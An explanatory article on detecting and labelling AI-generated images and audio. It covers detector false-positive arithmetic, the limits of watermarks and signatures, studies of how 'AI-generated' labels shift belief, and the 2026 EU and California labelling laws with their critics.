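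When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector's alarms are mostly false, as with the face-swap checks on bank customers. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine images. It would correctly flag 9,500 fakes and wrongly flag 49,500 genuine images.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
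| Fake images | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Genuine images | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All images | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 59,000 images, but only 9,500 of them (16%) are fake. If the platform labelled or removed every flagged image, about five in six of those labels or removals would be wrong. For half of the flags to be correct while the detector catches the same number of fakes, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

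The same detector is much more useful to a newsroom that examines only suspicious clips. If half of those clips are fake and the detector is 95% accurate, 95% of the flags will be correct. But some detectors' accuracy on current images is closer to 70%. At that rate, only 70% of the newsroom's flags would be correct, and only about 2% of the platform's.

The main advantage of a watermark over a trained detector is that it can wrongly flag far fewer genuine images. If a platform checked 990,000 genuine images for a watermark with a false-match rate of one in a million, it would expect about one mistake, compared with 49,500 for a detector with a 5% false-positive rate. But the watermark check would miss every fake from a generator that adds no watermark.

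### What a mark proves

A valid signature shows that a particular company or device signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is truthful. A camera that supports Content Credentials would sign a photograph of a staged scene just as it would one of a real event, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with a false date or caption.

A watermark also doesn't show how much of a picture AI made. Constantin points out that Google's detector doesn't distinguish a wholly generated file from one only edited with AI. According to its sample result, the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and the file may have changed since. A news photograph that an editor brightened with an AI tool might therefore get the same result as an invented scene. A politician could then use the result to make a misleading but plausible case for dismissing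 the photograph.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a file is authentic. Suppose half of the suspicious pictures that reach a newsroom are fake, and 30% of the fakes carry a mark that a checker can read. If the checker finds no mark, the chance that a picture is fake falls only from 50% to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.50) ≈ 41%. If 90% of fakes carried a readable mark, it would fall to about 9%. Wider coverage would make a missing mark more informative, except when the person making the fake deliberately chose an unmarked tool.

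OpenAI follows this reasoning in its own checker. When the checker finds no metadata or watermark in an image, it leaves open whether OpenAI's tools made it.

How much marks help also depends on whether anyone can check them. A parent who gets a call in a cloned voice has no file to check. An insurer or employer receives a file with every claim and could check it automatically, since OpenAI now lets organisations build verification into their own systems. Checking would cost far less than inspecting a damaged car, and it could catch people who made a fake receipt in ChatGPT without knowing about the watermark. A match would still not prove fraud, because an honest customer may have used AI to sharpen a photograph of real damage.

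### Do labels change what people believe?

A label can tell people that AI made something without changing what they think of its message. The Washington Post reported that Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. But in the *Digital Lyrebirds* experiments, telling people that a voice was AI-generated did not reduce their trust in it.

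Labels can also make people doubt true claims. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made participants rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when the headline was true or written by a person. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect.

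The experiments used headlines, and people may react differently to pictures and video. Still, the results illustrate a problem with labels that describe how an item was made. An AI-generated illustration of a true story would carry the same label as an AI-generated picture of a riot that never happened. A warning that the event did not happen would probably protect viewers better, but a person has to establish that first, because software that reads metadata cannot.

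People may also trust unlabelled pictures more once they get used to seeing labels. In Indicator's second audit, Instagram left 86% of the AI images unlabelled, so users who assumed that unlabelled images were authentic would often be wrong. The IPTC reports that Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in the same article that inconsistent labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

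### Labelling laws

The EU and California now require developers to mark AI-generated media. Both sets of rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the table shows how they have been phased in.

| Date | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New AI systems must mark their output; people who publish deepfakes must label them | Developers with over a million monthly users must add hidden marks and offer a free checker |
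| 30 September 2026 | | The duties extend to smaller developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before 2 August must mark their output | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Duties begin for large platforms and sites that host AI models |
| 1 January 2028 | | Duties begin for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers, which use the systems, have different duties. The EU delayed the marking duty for older systems (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The later date applied to ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the first Omni model because they came out in the spring.

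Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, the legal definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic fake of a damaged building could therefore count even if nobody appears in it.

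Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. Under the code, providers combine several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the section for providers. Companies that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

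California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video but not text. The hidden mark it requires must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, either directly or through a link. The mark must also include a unique identifier and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult" to remove, as far as technically feasible. Reuters' cropping test suggests that this standard may be hard to meet.

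California rewrote parts of the law less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes, which applied immediately. The new version removes the threshold of a million users. It also lets companies meet their obligation with another company's checker, which should help small developers because they could adopt a shared watermark instead of building their own. Minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes no longer require a mark, so fewer lightly edited photographs should carry one.

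Developers also no longer have to offer users a visible label, so people in California will depend more on platforms to read the hidden marks. The duties for large platforms start in January. Another measure signed the same day prohibits deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### Supporters and critics

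Supporters argue that marks don't have to be perfect to be useful. Sarah Barrington, who led the voice-clone experiments at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching only 90% of cases would still be "a great leap from 0". Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's AI transparency law, acknowledges in his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud, but argues that it gives voters and journalists another way to check where something came from.

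The companies that signed the EU code have reservations about it. Meta warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people and add to the regulatory burden, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026), and Google raised similar concerns about complexity. Meta would benefit from lighter rules, and its Instagram did worst in Indicator's audit, but the experiments on headlines partly support its worry about confusion.

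David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, drew the opposite conclusion from the same audit. He told Indicator it confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The evidence supports him about the platforms. They had been promising to label AI content for about two years, and many of the failures came from incompatible formats, a problem they could have solved by coordinating, without a law.

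People who intend to deceive can avoid marks the same way they avoid filters, by choosing another tool. Labelling laws may have more effect on people who make a misleading picture with whatever product is already on their phone, and on people who share it without knowing it is fake.

The size of the fines could limit even that benefit. California can fine a company $5,000 per violation and counts each day separately, so a single violation that lasted a year would cost $1.825 million (365 × $5,000). That would be serious for a small developer but trivial for Google or Meta, unless a court treated each unmarked image as a separate violation.
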